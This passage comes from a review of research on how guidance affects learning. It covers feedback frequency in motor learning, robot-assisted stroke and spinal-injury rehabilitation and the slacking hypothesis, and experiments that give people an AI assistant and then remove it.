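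Carolee Winstein, a doctoral student in the same laboratory, studied a more complex task, in which people learned to move a lever in a particular pattern. In her best-known experiment, published with Schmidt in 1990, one group received feedback after every attempt. The other received it after half of its attempts, often at first and then gradually less, which is called fading. The second group did better on a delayed test without feedback. This is the classic evidence for fading, but the groups differed in both the amount of feedback and its schedule, so the experiment doesn't show that fading works better than the same amount of feedback spread evenly.

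### What the combined evidence shows

The combined evidence for the guidance hypothesis is weak, even though the hypothesis became a textbook principle. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, analysed 61 papers with 2,228 participants. Reducing the frequency of feedback had no significant effect during practice, shortly afterwards or on a delayed test. The effect also did not change significantly between practice and the delayed test, although such a change is the hypothesis's main prediction. Results varied widely between studies, and none of the study features examined explained why.

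A smaller analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, covers 37 studies with 1,145 participants. It expresses each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The advantage of less feedback was 0.06 on immediate tests and 0.21 on delayed ones. If 0.21 is right, the average person in the reduced-feedback group scores higher than about 58% of the people who received feedback every time. The advantage was larger on delayed tests, as predicted, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size (*p* = 0.47).

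These studies were too small to be conclusive. The 75 comparisons in McKay and colleagues' analysis averaged about 30 people each, or 15 per group. With groups of 15, a true effect of 0.21 would reach statistical significance less than one time in ten. Detecting it four times in five would take about 350 people per group.

When journals prefer significant results, published small studies tend to exaggerate effects, because a small study can reach significance only if it happens to find a large difference. McKay and colleagues used a z-curve analysis, which estimates from the spread of significant results how often such studies would detect an effect, and concluded that the studies were severely underpowered. McKay et al. (2023), in *The combination of reporting bias and underpowered study designs*, cite evidence that research on movement learning as a whole suffers from low power, large numbers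 of statistical tests and selective reporting.

The evidence that feedback itself helps is stronger. *Feedback for Promoting Motor Skill Learning in Physical Education* combines 15 studies with 853 participants and estimates that feedback improves learning by 0.47 standard deviations compared with none, although the plausible range is 0.01 to 0.93. How often to give it is less clear. In an earlier meta-analysis, Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) found that the reversal between practice and later tests appeared only with particular laboratory tasks, after extensive practice, and when people were adjusting something like the speed of a movement. They concluded only that feedback after every attempt is unnecessary. The evidence supports this version of the hypothesis best, because giving less feedback has caused no detectable harm on average.

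More complex skills may need more feedback. In *Frequent feedback enhances complex motor skill learning*, 27 people practised slalom movements on a ski simulator, with feedback during all, half or none of their attempts. The paper concludes in favour of frequent feedback. In *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning*, people received feedback on none, 33%, 67% or all of their attempts at a balancing task, and only the 67% group improved. The researchers counted this as support for the guidance hypothesis. But the 33% group had less guidance than the 67% group and did not improve, so the result does not suggest that less guidance is generally better.

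### When the help is a force

Unlike feedback given after an attempt, a guiding force changes the learner's movement as it happens. Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer give two reasons why such guidance could reduce learning. First, the force changes the task. A pen that a robot holds near a line behaves differently from an ordinary pen, so muscle commands that work with one may not work with the other. Second, the robot does part of the task, so the learner has less need to work out how to do that part.

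In 1994 Winstein and colleagues had people practise moving to a target with either physical guidance or knowledge of results, provided either frequently or on a fading schedule. Frequent physical guidance led to the worst retention. The two groups that had received frequent help of either kind were the least accurate on the transfer test.

This experiment suggests that frequent force may do more harm than frequent information, at least to retention of the practised movement. The meta-analysis by McKay and colleagues covers only information that people received after an attempt, so it can't confirm or refute this, and its weak results don't show that guiding forces are harmless.

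Research on guiding forces has produced mixed results too. *Task-Based Hybrid Shared Control for Training Through Forceful Interaction* (Fitzsimons, Kalinowska and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which robots moved people along a correct path. Some found moderate gains over unassisted practice, while others found that the guidance interfered with learning.

### Guidance compared with larger errors

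If errors drive learning, as in the treadmill model, a robot might teach more by making them larger, a method called *error amplification*. The robot pushes a person further off course, or a screen shows a mistake as bigger than it was.

Williams, Tremblay and Carnahan (2016), in *It Pays to Go Off-Track*, tested the idea with a curve-tracing task. A device reduced one group's errors, increased another's and applied no forces to the rest, and everyone took retention and transfer tests the next day. People whose errors the device increased performed worst during practice, but the next-day tests showed that this practice had helped them learn, so judging the methods by practice scores alone would have meant rejecting the more useful one.

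Timing tasks have given different results. Fitzsimons and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which Milot and colleagues found that guidance worked better for less skilled people, while error amplification was most effective for people who were not novices. *Comparison of haptic guidance and error amplification robotic trainings* (Bouchard, Corriveau and Milot, 2015) compared the two methods in 32 healthy people with an average age of 68. The participants played a pinball-like game in which they had to trigger a hand robot at the right moment to send a falling ball towards a target. Only guidance improved their learning, and the improvement did not carry over to targets they had not practised.

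Guidance may suit timing tasks because timing is hard to convey in other ways. People can see a curve before they trace it, but they have to feel or watch a movement to learn when it should start. A beginner can tell from an enlarged timing error that the attempt was bad, but still hasn't been shown a good one.

*Bayesian Estimation of Potential Performance Improvement Elicited by Robot-Guided Training* reports that guidance made no difference on average to errors in position. But when the researchers divided participants by initial skill, the low-skilled group had improved significantly in both position and timing, while the high-skilled group had changed little. Some of this pattern may be a statistical artefact, because people who score unusually badly on one test tend to score closer to average on the next, with or without guidance. Comparing guided and unguided beginners would show how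 much of the improvement came from the guidance.

### Effects on motivation

Practising with enlarged errors can be discouraging. In *Haptic Error Modulation Outperforms Visual Error Amplification*, healthy people learned a new way of walking, and those who saw exaggerated errors on a screen felt less competent during training than the control group. The difference vanished once the researchers removed the exaggeration. The group that saw exaggerated errors also reported a larger rise in interest and enjoyment than the others.

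Another group in the same experiment trained with a robot that combined guidance and error amplification. They stayed as interested as before and felt more competent. According to the paper's title, this method also produced better learning than exaggerating errors on the screen. A designer may therefore be able to make practice harder without making people feel they are failing.

Another way to protect motivation is to let learners choose their own help. In one experiment in *Effects of self-control of feedback timing on motor learning*, 14 people could choose before each attempt whether to see feedback during the movement or only afterwards. They chose feedback during the movement on 61% of attempts in the first block of practice, 45% in the second and 29% in the third, gradually reducing their own help without being told to. A separate group that received feedback during every movement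 was more accurate throughout practice, but its accuracy was measured while it had that help.

Psychologists have claimed that such choices improve both motivation and learning, but there is little evidence that they improve learning. After correcting for the selective publication of positive results, McKay, Yantha and colleagues (2022) estimated the average benefit at *g* = 0.11, even smaller than the uncertain benefit of less frequent feedback. They concluded that it was small and not yet distinguishable from zero. The more recent *Self-Controlled Feedback and Behavioral Outcomes in Motor Skill Learning* also found signs of publication bias on both retention and transfer tests. People may still be sensible about gradually reducing help when they have the choice.

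### The challenge point framework

In 2004, Guadagnoli and Lee proposed the *challenge point framework* to explain why the same kind of help benefits some learners and not others. It separates two kinds of difficulty. Nominal difficulty belongs to the task itself, so a complicated curve is nominally harder to trace than a straight line for everyone. Functional difficulty is how hard the task is for a particular person under particular practice conditions. The same curve is functionally harder for a beginner than for an expert, and easier for both when a robot guides the pen.

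In this account, learning requires information that the person does not already have. An expert tracing a straight line learns almost nothing, because the outcome is predictable. As functional difficulty increases, each attempt provides more information, but people can interpret only so much at once, so beyond some level of difficulty they learn less. The level at which a person learns most is called the optimal challenge point, and it moves towards harder conditions as the person becomes more skilled.

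Performance during practice declines as functional difficulty rises, so the conditions that produce the best practice scores are usually easier than the ones that produce the most learning. Williams and colleagues' curve-tracing results fit this pattern.

Guidance lowers functional difficulty, and error amplification raises it. For a beginner, a hard timing task is already beyond the optimal difficulty, so guidance makes it manageable. A skilled person may be well below the optimal difficulty and benefit from larger errors. The framework also predicts that frequent feedback helps most when the task is complex, as on the ski simulator, and that less frequent feedback is enough for simple tasks.

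The framework's weakness is that it provides no way to measure functional difficulty in advance. We can always say afterward that the task was too hard if guidance helped, or too easy if it didn't. In a stricter test, researchers would predict opposite results for beginners and skilled people, then assign people from both groups to guidance or error amplification on the same task. Milot and colleagues found roughly that pattern. McKay and colleagues, however, found nothing that reliably distinguished the studies in which less feedback helped from those in which it didn't, though the studies were so small that they might have missed a real difference.

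The framework also doesn't specify the most important number for a controller, the success rate it should aim for. A robot can hold a person's success rate near a chosen level, as Squeri and colleagues' robot did, but these experiments don't determine what that level should be either.

### A robot that only blocks wrong moves

Fitzsimons and colleagues tried a robot that helps without doing any of the task. It lets a person's correct pushes through and cancels harmful ones. It doesn't replace a cancelled push with a better one, so a person who never finds the right movement still fails.

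In each 30-second attempt, participants tried to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging down to standing upright and then keep it balanced. The pendulum hung from a cart on a screen. The participants, all right-handed, moved the cart by moving their left arm from side to side while strapped to the robot.

About 60 times a second, the robot's computer calculated a good push from the position and speed of the cart and pendulum. It then compared this push with the person's own. In the stricter of two versions, it accepted the person's push only if

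*u*_c · *u*_p > 0

where *u*_c is the computer's push and *u*_p is the person's, and if the angle between them was small. The cart could move only left or right, so this meant that the person had to push in the same direction as the computer would have. When the robot rejected a push, it cancelled the force and the arm kept moving at its current speed. The person could feel that the push had had no effect but not what to do instead.

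The more lenient version calculated whether good control over a short period afterwards could make up for the person's push. If so, it accepted the push, even when a better one was available. This let people try different strategies, and the robot intervened less often.

#### Learning within a day

Twenty-eight people tested the lenient version. Each made three sets of 30 attempts on the same day. The robot was active during the second set for 18 of them, while the other ten, the control group, practised without it throughout. While the robot was active, the group of 18 kept the pendulum balanced for an average of 2.4 seconds per attempt, compared with 1.4 seconds for the control group.

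Everyone made the final set of attempts without the robot. From the first set to the last, the group that had trained with the robot improved more than the control group in how quickly they got the pendulum upright, how far it was from its goal, and how its movement was distributed around the goal. They did not improve significantly more in how long they kept it balanced. The test came too soon after training to measure retention.

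#### Retention after a week

The researchers used the stricter version to test retention. Twenty people practised first with the robot and a week later without it. Another 20 did the sessions in the opposite order, and 13 practised without it both times. The robot's immediate effect was large. The 40 people who tried both conditions succeeded in 79% of attempts with it and 35% without it.

A week later, that advantage had mostly disappeared. The people who had trained with the robot did not balance the pendulum significantly longer than the control group or get it upright significantly sooner. But their average error was slightly lower (0.621 versus 0.629, on a scale where doing nothing scores 1), and they kept the pendulum's movement closer to the goal overall. Fitzsimons and colleagues concluded from these last two measures that training with the robot had improved retention.

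The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers' test treated 990 attempts by 33 people as independent, but attempts by the same person tend to be similar. Treating them as independent exaggerates certainty, and even then the difference in error only just reached significance (*p* = 0.0499). An analysis that accounted for which person made each attempt found no significant overall difference on any measure. It did find that the trained group started the second session closer to the goal, and that the control group caught up by the end.

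The robot may therefore have given people a head start that a few minutes of ordinary practice could replace. But the trained group was not detectably worse off a week later, even though the robot had more than doubled their success rate and they had never attempted the task without it before that second session. This may be because every successful swing still came from the person's own pushes. Fitzsimons and colleagues did not test that explanation by comparing their robot with one that supplied the correct push.

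The robot also rejected fewer pushes when a person was doing better in an attempt, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.71 in magnitude, depending on the performance measure. This adjustment required no forgetting factor or other fading rule because the robot helped only by blocking mistakes, and skilled people made fewer of them.

### Limits of short experiments

In experiments like these, researchers can randomly assign people to different kinds of help, keep the amount of practice equal and remove the help at a set time. This lets them show that a particular kind of help changes what people do afterwards, which is much harder to establish outside the laboratory.

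These later tests usually come only a few minutes or days after practice, though, and a week is a long delay in this literature. The problem extends beyond laboratory tasks. *Technology-mediated feedback in instrumental music practice, performance, and learning* notes that some studies of musicians test them only within the same session.

Most participants in these experiments are young and healthy, and many are college students who can practise the whole task unaided from the start. A finding that they learn better without help may not apply to patients who can't practise without it.

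Finally, nearly all of these participants were learning a new skill. They had no reason to care about swinging a simulated pendulum after the experiment, and no established skill that the help could erode. The experiments therefore measure how help affects the way people learn a skill and provide almost no evidence about deskilling.

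## Clinical trials and measurements with patients

Patients often work much less hard when a robot helps them, and researchers have measured the difference. It is harder to establish whether this slows their recovery, because researchers can measure effort in an afternoon, but a trial of recovery takes months and has to compare the robot with some other treatment.

### How much effort patients save

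In one experiment, twelve people with incomplete spinal cord injuries who could still walk stepped on a treadmill both with a stiff robot that guided their legs and steadied their trunk and with therapists who helped by hand where necessary. When the patients tried to follow the robot's movements, they used about 60% less energy than with the therapists, according to Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer. The muscles that swing the leg forward were also less active.

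The differences shrank when the researchers asked the patients to try as hard as they could in the robot. But the muscles that point the toes down became more active while the leg was swinging forward, when a walker needs to keep the toes up. Some of the extra effort may therefore have gone into the wrong movement.

Slacking explains only part of the energy saving. Patients used less energy even when standing still if the robot held them steady. *Rethinking the tools in the toolbox*, a 2022 commentary on the Lokomat treadmill robot, points out that swinging the legs accounts for only about 10% of the energy of walking. Most of the rest goes into pushing the body forward, supporting its weight and keeping it balanced. The Lokomat mainly helps with the swing, but its frame can also restrict the other movements, leaving the patient less to do. If the frame does this, a controller that gradually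 reduces only the swing force would leave most of the saving in place.

Making the robot more compliant isn't always enough to get patients to participate more actively either. In another experiment on people with incomplete spinal cord injuries, a more compliant setting let the legs move more variably but didn't significantly raise heart rate or muscle activity compared with the stiff setting. Patients participated more actively when they could also choose the timing of their steps.

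### Distraction and sound

Effort also depends on what the patient is paying attention to. *Effect of visual distraction and auditory feedback on patient effort* (Secoli, Milot and colleagues, 2011) studied this with Pneu-WREX, the arm robot described earlier, whose help fades when errors are small. People used their left arm to follow a dot from side to side on a screen. In some rounds they also had to watch the corners of the screen and click a mouse with the other hand when a target symbol appeared.

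In one round, the researchers had each person relax completely so that the robot carried the whole arm. This let them measure the arm's weight and compare it with the robot's force in the other rounds. Thirteen people whose left arm was weak after a stroke held up about half of that arm's weight during the basic exercise. When the symbols appeared, the robot carried roughly another quarter of the weight, so the patients' own contribution fell by half, and their vertical tracking error doubled.

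In another round, the researchers combined the symbols with a beep that repeated faster as the hand strayed further from the target. With the beep, effort and accuracy were close to their levels in the basic exercise. The patients still paid attention to the symbols, responding correctly to 63% of them with the beep and 65% without it. The beep also increased effort when there was no distraction.

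Errors may renew effort only if the person notices them. A patient watching the corner of the screen misses the gap between hand and target, and the beep provides that information. This would fit the earlier treadmill model, with distraction weakening the response to error. But the experiment did not test this explanation directly, and the sound may just have made people more alert.

Distraction did not significantly increase the robot's help for 13 healthy people, or for five stroke patients who used their unaffected arm. Secoli and colleagues suggest that controlling a weak arm is easier to disrupt because it takes more attention. But the healthy group was much younger than the patients, and the difference between weak and unaffected arms among the stroke patients was not significant (*p* = 0.11). The experiment also took place in one session, so although it shows that a designer can restore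 patients' lost effort, it doesn't show whether doing so improves their recovery.

### When robot therapy did worse

If slacking seriously harms recovery, robot therapy should sometimes do worse than therapy without a robot. Reinkensmeyer knows of only two clinical trials in which robot therapy did significantly worse than the comparison treatment. One used an early Lokomat that did not actively counter slacking, and the other used a robot that moved the patient's wrist passively. The second trial did not compare a robot with a therapist, which weakens the two trials as evidence about slacking.

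#### The Lokomat trials

*Multicenter randomized clinical trial evaluating the effectiveness of the Lokomat* (Hidler, Nichols and colleagues, 2009) compared gait training in the Lokomat with conventional gait training by therapists. Sixty-three people who had had a stroke within the previous six months completed 24 one-hour sessions of one or the other. After eight weeks, people's chosen walking speed had risen by 0.12 metres per second in the Lokomat group and 0.25 in the conventional group. The conventional group was still ahead three months later.

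Scheduled training time cannot explain the result, because it was the same for both groups. But the trial scores only five out of ten on PEDro, a database that rates physiotherapy trials. The people who measured the outcomes were not blind to the treatment, for example, and the analysis did not keep every patient in their originally assigned group.

A third trial arguably belongs alongside Reinkensmeyer's two. Hornby and colleagues compared the Lokomat with help from therapists in 48 people with long-standing strokes who could already walk. After four weeks, walking speed had risen by 0.07 metres per second with the robot and 0.13 with the therapists. The gap was smaller in a four-week trial by Husemann and colleagues, where speed rose by 0.05 with the robot and 0.08 with the therapists.

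A much smaller trial had the opposite result. *The Effect of Robotic Assisted Gait Training With Lokomat® on Balance Control*, a review of 13 studies, includes an experiment by Mayr and colleagues with 16 patients in the early months after a stroke. They set the Lokomat's guidance to its maximum, which should have encouraged slacking. Eight patients had three weeks of robot training, three of conventional therapy and three more of robot training. The other eight had conventional therapy first and last, with robot training in between. The group with more robot training improved more on a scale of general movement. The groups were so small that this is weak evidence, but it shows that strong guidance does not always lead to a worse result.

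Where the Lokomat did worse, reduced effort is only one possible explanation. Secoli and colleagues mention two others: the robot may produce the wrong sensations, and its steps may vary too little. Hasson, Manczurowsky and colleagues (2023), in *Neurorehabilitation robotics*, develop the second idea. A therapist never pushes in exactly the same way on two steps, so a patient cannot adapt to one predictable pattern of help. They argue that this "messiness" may make what the patient learns more durable, but say its benefits remain an open question. Hidler and colleagues' result cannot distinguish between these explanations, because therapists and the Lokomat differ in all three ways.

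#### The wrist trial

In the other trial, *A Comparison between Electromyography (EMG)-Driven Robot and Passive Motion Device* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2009), both groups used robots. Twenty-seven people with long-standing strokes were assigned to one of two machines for 20 sessions. Each session had 70 cycles of bending and straightening the wrist, over the same range and at the same speed in both groups.

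For 15 patients, the robot added force in proportion to the electrical activity of the wrist muscles, so it gave no help when those muscles were inactive. For the other 12, the passive group, a motor moved the wrist whether they tried or not. The group that had to use its muscles improved on the Fugl-Meyer scale of arm movement, and its gain at the shoulder and elbow lasted at least three months. After training, this group also scored higher than the passive group for the wrist and hand. Wrist stiffness fell in both groups at first, but it had increased again in the passive group by the three-month test.

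The trial therefore supports the view that patients need to take an active part, but it is weaker evidence on how much help an active patient should have. Only the active group pushed against a resisting force and followed a target on a screen, so the groups differed in more than the link between effort and help. Neither group changed significantly on the trial's two tests of practical function, which measured arm use and independence in daily life.

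### Robots and other therapy at equal dose

In the larger trials, robot therapy usually works about as well as the same amount of other therapy. The largest trial for the arm is RATULS, which Rodgers and colleagues published in 2019. They randomly assigned 770 British stroke patients to training with MIT-MANUS robots, an enhanced therapy programme in which patients repeatedly practised everyday tasks, or usual care. The robot and enhanced therapy groups had 45-minute sessions three times a week for 12 weeks.

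After three months, 44% of the robot group had reached the trial's threshold for improved arm function, compared with 50% in the enhanced programme of equally intensive human therapy and 42% in usual care. None of the differences was statistically significant, so neither kind of extra training was clearly better than usual care.

Pooled results are slightly more favourable. A 2018 Cochrane review of 45 trials with 1,619 people found that robotic and other electromechanical arm training improved arm function and daily activities. The review advised caution because the trials differed widely in their patients and treatments. A later meta-analysis by de Iaco and colleagues, which *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* summarises, covered 90 trials with about 2,500 people. Patients gained an average of about two points on the 66-point Fugl-Meyer scale, but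 there was no matching gain in what they could do with the arm, such as lifting objects or using the hand for fine work.

Patients' results vary widely around these averages. Reinkensmeyer estimates that about 30% of people get a clinically significant benefit from robot therapy, and that the variation between people is nearly as large as the average benefit. A robot could therefore give some patients too much help and others the right amount, and the average would not show this.

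The evidence on walking also differs between groups of patients. Hasson and colleagues report that a 2020 clinical practice guideline does not recommend current forms of robotic treadmill training for people who can already walk and whose stroke, spinal cord injury or brain injury happened more than six months ago. A Cochrane review of 62 trials, published the same year, found that people were more likely to walk independently if they had electromechanical gait training as well as physiotherapy. Those who could not yet walk, and those in the first three months after a stroke, seemed to benefit most.

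These conclusions are compatible, because someone who can already walk can reduce their effort when a robot takes over, whereas someone who can't walk may get no stepping practice without it. But spontaneous recovery is fastest in the early months, and early training may work better for biological reasons, so the difference in results does not show that slacking is the cause.

### Whether fading the help improves recovery

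None of these large comparisons tests assist-as-needed itself. RATULS compared whole programmes of therapy, not different amounts of help from the same robot. Trials of adaptive controllers have the same problem. In 2012 Reinkensmeyer's group published a comparison of Pneu-WREX with conventional table-top exercises for people with long-standing strokes. Any difference in results in such a comparison could come from the computer games, the support for the arm or the movements practised, rather than the rule that gradually reduces the help.

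Tests of new controllers often end well before recovery can be measured. *Performance-based robotic assistance during rhythmic arm exercises* (Leconte and Ronsse, 2016) tested a controller on two stroke patients who moved a handle in circles. The robot helped separately with movements that were too jerky, too slow or too small, and only when it detected the problem. The patients moved better with the help and did not slack. Most of the help smoothed the movement, and this smoothing added no energy on average. This is a reasonable first test, but it measured performance with assistance, so it doesn't show whether either patient would move better a month later.

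#### High against low assistance

Rowe and colleagues addressed the question more directly in 2017, in *Robotic Assistance for Training Finger Movement Using a Hebbian Model*. Thirty people with lasting effects from a stroke played a musical game by moving their fingers to targets in time with the notes, while a robot called FINGER helped them. The robot gave one group enough help to hit 82% of the targets, and the other only enough to hit 55%. Each person made about 8,000 movements over nine sessions in three weeks.

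The main outcome was the change in how many small blocks a person could move from one box to another in a minute. A month after training, both groups had improved, with no significant difference between them. The group with more help was more motivated. It also gained more on two secondary measures, the Fugl-Meyer scale and pinch strength, particularly among people with more severe finger weakness.

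This result counts against the rule that less help is always better. But the researchers designed the training so that both groups made the same number of movements, of the same size and with similar effort. Extra help is thought to slow recovery by letting patients slack, which reduces their effort, and this design largely prevented that. The trial suggests that generous help is safe when the patient keeps working, but it didn't test what happens when an ordinary robot lets the patient stop.

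A recent meta-analysis, *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation*, reports a similar result: in trials that took account of other differences between treatments, robotic assistance reduced impairment by about 0.4 standard deviations. These trials included only about 300 people in total, and chance does not explain about 70% of the variation in their results. If the estimate is right, physical help adds to the benefit of practice. The estimate does not show how much help is best, or whether withdrawing help gradually is better than keeping it constant.

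A more direct test would use the same robot and movements for two groups of patients and vary only the forgetting rate. If the group whose assistance faded faster recovered more, and its extra effort explained the difference, that would be good evidence for assist-as-needed.

### Patients who slack more gain less

Casadio and Sanguineti, whose model of nine stroke patients appeared earlier, found that patients who slacked more gained less on the Fugl-Meyer scale over the course of therapy. This correlation is the most direct link between slacking and recovery. They measured slacking by estimating how strongly the robot's help reduced each patient's voluntary control on the next attempt.

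Slacking may have caused the smaller gains, since less effort means less practice at producing the movement. But small gains could also have led to slacking, because a patient who sees no progress after several sessions may stop trying so hard. The model would record this as a stronger response to help.

Another factor could also cause patients both to slack and to gain less from training. Reinkensmeyer and colleagues found that people with a poor sense of where their fingers are did not benefit from intensive robotic hand training, and about half of people who have had a stroke have such a deficit. Someone who can't feel the position of a limb may have trouble learning to move it, and may not notice how much of the movement the robot is doing. That person would slack more and gain less even if slacking did no harm. Tiredness or depression could produce the same pattern.

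With only nine patients, one or two unusual cases could also create or hide a correlation. A larger study could measure sensation and mood and adjust for them, but not for causes its designers didn't think to measure. Randomly assigning patients to different fading rates would deal with those unmeasured causes too.

### The argument for more help

The slacking hypothesis concerns effort during each movement, but recovery also depends on how many movements a patient makes. Reinkensmeyer, who did much of the research on slacking, argues for physical help partly because he has come to believe that patients need far more practice than ordinary rehabilitation provides. He thinks help reconnects the intention to move with an actual movement, so people succeed more often, feel more competent and keep practicing.

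One of his group's recent devices, Boost, is a wheelchair armrest for severely weak patients in hospital after a stroke. It supports the arm so that they can practise straightening the elbow while they sit. Patients using it added about 300 movements a day without direct supervision. Many of them cannot make the movement without help, so a rule requiring unaided effort would exclude them.

Someone who uses 60% less energy per minute in the robot, as in the treadmill measurements, would have to walk 2.5 times as long to do the same total work. A robot that let patients walk that much longer might do no harm, or even some good, while one that replaced therapist-assisted walking minute for minute would cut the total work by 60%. This calculation assumes that a long, easy session is worth as much as a shorter, harder one, which may well be wrong. Still, whether help is excessive depends on how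 much patients practise as well as on their effort per movement.

### Effort, challenge and motivation in one model

*A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation*, published in 2026, puts these competing effects in one diagram. Arrows run from the things a therapist can set, such as the task, its difficulty and the amount of help, through the patient's response to the eventual improvement. The model defines the amount of help as

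*a* = |*f*| / |*h* + *f*|

where *f* is the robot's force, *h* is the patient's own force and the bars mean the size of each. The value is zero without help and one when the patient contributes nothing. In the earlier example of lifting an arm to a shelf, a patient who supplies 15 of the necessary 20 newtons receives an assistance of 5/20, or 0.25.

In the model, help affects recovery in several ways. It makes the exercise less challenging, which can raise or lower motivation, because patients get bored when the challenge is very low and frustrated when it is very high. Help also raises motivation directly. Motivation increases effort, which promotes recovery. A larger assisted movement also produces more sensation from the limb, which may support recovery even if the patient's effort stays the same.

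More help can therefore make a frustrating exercise manageable for a patient who fails at nearly every reach, but boring for one who already reaches most targets. The model also represents total effort as the product of three factors, which depend on motivation, prescribed training time and the severity of the patient's weakness, so more training time can compensate for lower motivation unless motivation falls to zero.

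The paper presents the diagram as a set of hypotheses, and some arrows have more evidence than others. Studies have linked challenge to motivation, and motivation to effort. The path through sensation has less support, because no one has directly tested whether it explains part of the benefit of robotic help. People with a poor sense of finger position gain less from robotic training, which fits this path, but they may gain less from any kind of training.

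The model also has trouble representing the assist-as-needed controllers that prompted the question. In its diagram, the task determines the amount of help, and no arrow runs from the patient's effort to the robot. An assist-as-needed robot creates a loop, because its force responds to errors that depend on the patient's effort, and this type of diagram cannot contain loops. The paper proposes linking a series of diagrams, one for each period of training, so that improvement in one period changes the patient's impairment in the next. Representing slacking from one movement to the next would require very short periods, each with an added arrow from the patient's last effort to the robot's next force.

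The diagram is still useful for planning experiments. Suppose researchers want to know whether help itself motivates people, apart from making the task easier. Comparing high and low assistance is not enough, because the group with more help also succeeds more often. Under the model, the researchers should randomly assign the amount of help while keeping challenge and feedback the same, for example by giving the group with more help smaller or more distant targets so that both groups succeed equally often.

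## Experiments that give people an AI assistant and then remove it

An AI assistant is easier to withdraw than a therapy robot. A researcher can give one to hundreds of people over the internet, remove it partway through, and compare them with people who never had it. Several teams have run such experiments, with conflicting results. After using an assistant, people did worse alone in some experiments, and better or about the same in others.

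### Giving up when the assistant disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with sums like 3/5 + 1/4 and building up to three-step calculations. The researchers gave 191 of them, chosen at random, a chat assistant based on GPT-5 for the first 12 problems. It already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the result. The other 163 people worked alone. Everyone saw the correct solution after a wrong answer and could skip a problem by clicking a button.

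The assistant disappeared without warning after the twelfth problem. People had been told in the instructions that it would be missing for some problems, but not which ones. Everyone then worked on the same three problems alone. People given the assistant earlier solved 57% of them on average, compared with 74% for the control group, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. They also skipped 20% of the problems, compared with 11% for the control group.

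Liu and colleagues interpret the extra skipping as a loss of persistence, because a wrong guess carried no penalty. But pay didn't depend on correct answers, so skipping carried no penalty either. Skipped problems also counted as unsolved, so the two results overlap. People in the AI group tried but failed to solve 23% of the problems, against 15% in the control group, so they made more mistakes as well as skipping more often.

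#### The attrition flaw

To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people with the assistant could pass this filter by copying its answers. The filter and a simple attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. As a result, the control group lost many of its weakest members, while most of the weakest people in the AI group remained.

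This could account for much of the difference. If the filter had removed the same share of both groups, it would have removed about 44 more people from the AI group. If those 44 solved none of the test problems, the other 141 averaged 75%, and the gap disappears without the 44. If they solved a quarter of the problems, the others averaged 67%, and less than half the gap remains.

Liu and colleagues acknowledged the flaw and fixed it in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first tried three easy problems alone, and the researchers kept those who solved at least one and passed the attention check. This time they excluded 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. They also gave the control group a side panel with worked solutions that everyone had already seen, so both groups lost something from the screen before the test.

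The drop in correct answers remained, but it was less than half as large. The AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. With three test problems each, the gap amounts to roughly one extra unsolved problem for every six people. The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.239). Among people who had solved all three easy problems at the start, the AI group still solved fewer test problems (78% against 85%), and the difference in skipping was again not significant.

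#### Reading instead of arithmetic

The third experiment used reading questions like those on the SAT, an American college admissions test. After a practice question, 201 people answered five questions with or without the assistant and then three alone. Among those kept in the analysis, the AI group got 76% right and the control group 89%, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations. The researchers counted any answer given in under five seconds as a skip, because nobody could have read the texts in that time. The AI group skipped 8% of the questions and the control group 1%, a significant difference.

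So the loss of persistence is reasonably clear for reading and uncertain for fractions. Differences in the instructions may also have contributed. In the second and third experiments, the control group was strongly encouraged to take their time, and in the second to use pen and paper, while the AI group was told to feel free to ask for hints, answers or solutions. In the reading experiment, the control group's side panel also gave general tips, such as eliminating wrong answers, that the AI group never saw. People may have carried this advice into the test. Giving both groups the same advice would have ruled out this explanation.

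All three tests came immediately after the assistant disappeared, so they don't show whether the effect lasts an hour or a month.

### Learning something unfamiliar

Most adults learned fractions at school. An assistant might do more harm to someone learning a subject for the first time, or it might do more good because it can explain ideas that are new to them.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and were told to work as fast as possible. Half had a chat assistant that could write the complete, correct code. All 52 programmers then took a quiz without AI.

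The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. The paper gives this as 17%, although 4.15 points is closer to 15% of the total. The assistant did not save significant time on average. According to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, the quiz covered concepts that people had used just a few minutes earlier.

The widest gap was on questions about finding faults in code. Screen recordings suggest that programmers without AI did better on these because they had run into more errors during the tasks, a median of three compared with one in the AI group. Some errors were typing mistakes, but others came from misunderstanding how Trio works, and fixing those required learning the ideas that the quiz tested.

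The recordings also showed that some people pasted the assistant's code while others typed it out by hand. Those who typed it took longer but did not score noticeably better. Retyping a solution is mostly typing practice, so it doesn't train programming the way pushing a robot's handle trains a patient's movement.

In an early pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin therefore switched to another recruitment platform and also checked these recordings for AI use. Liu and colleagues also recruited online. They asked participants not to use outside tools, but some may have done so anyway.

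A similar loss appeared after a much longer delay. Barcaui's *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* describes a trial in which business students learned about artificial intelligence either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

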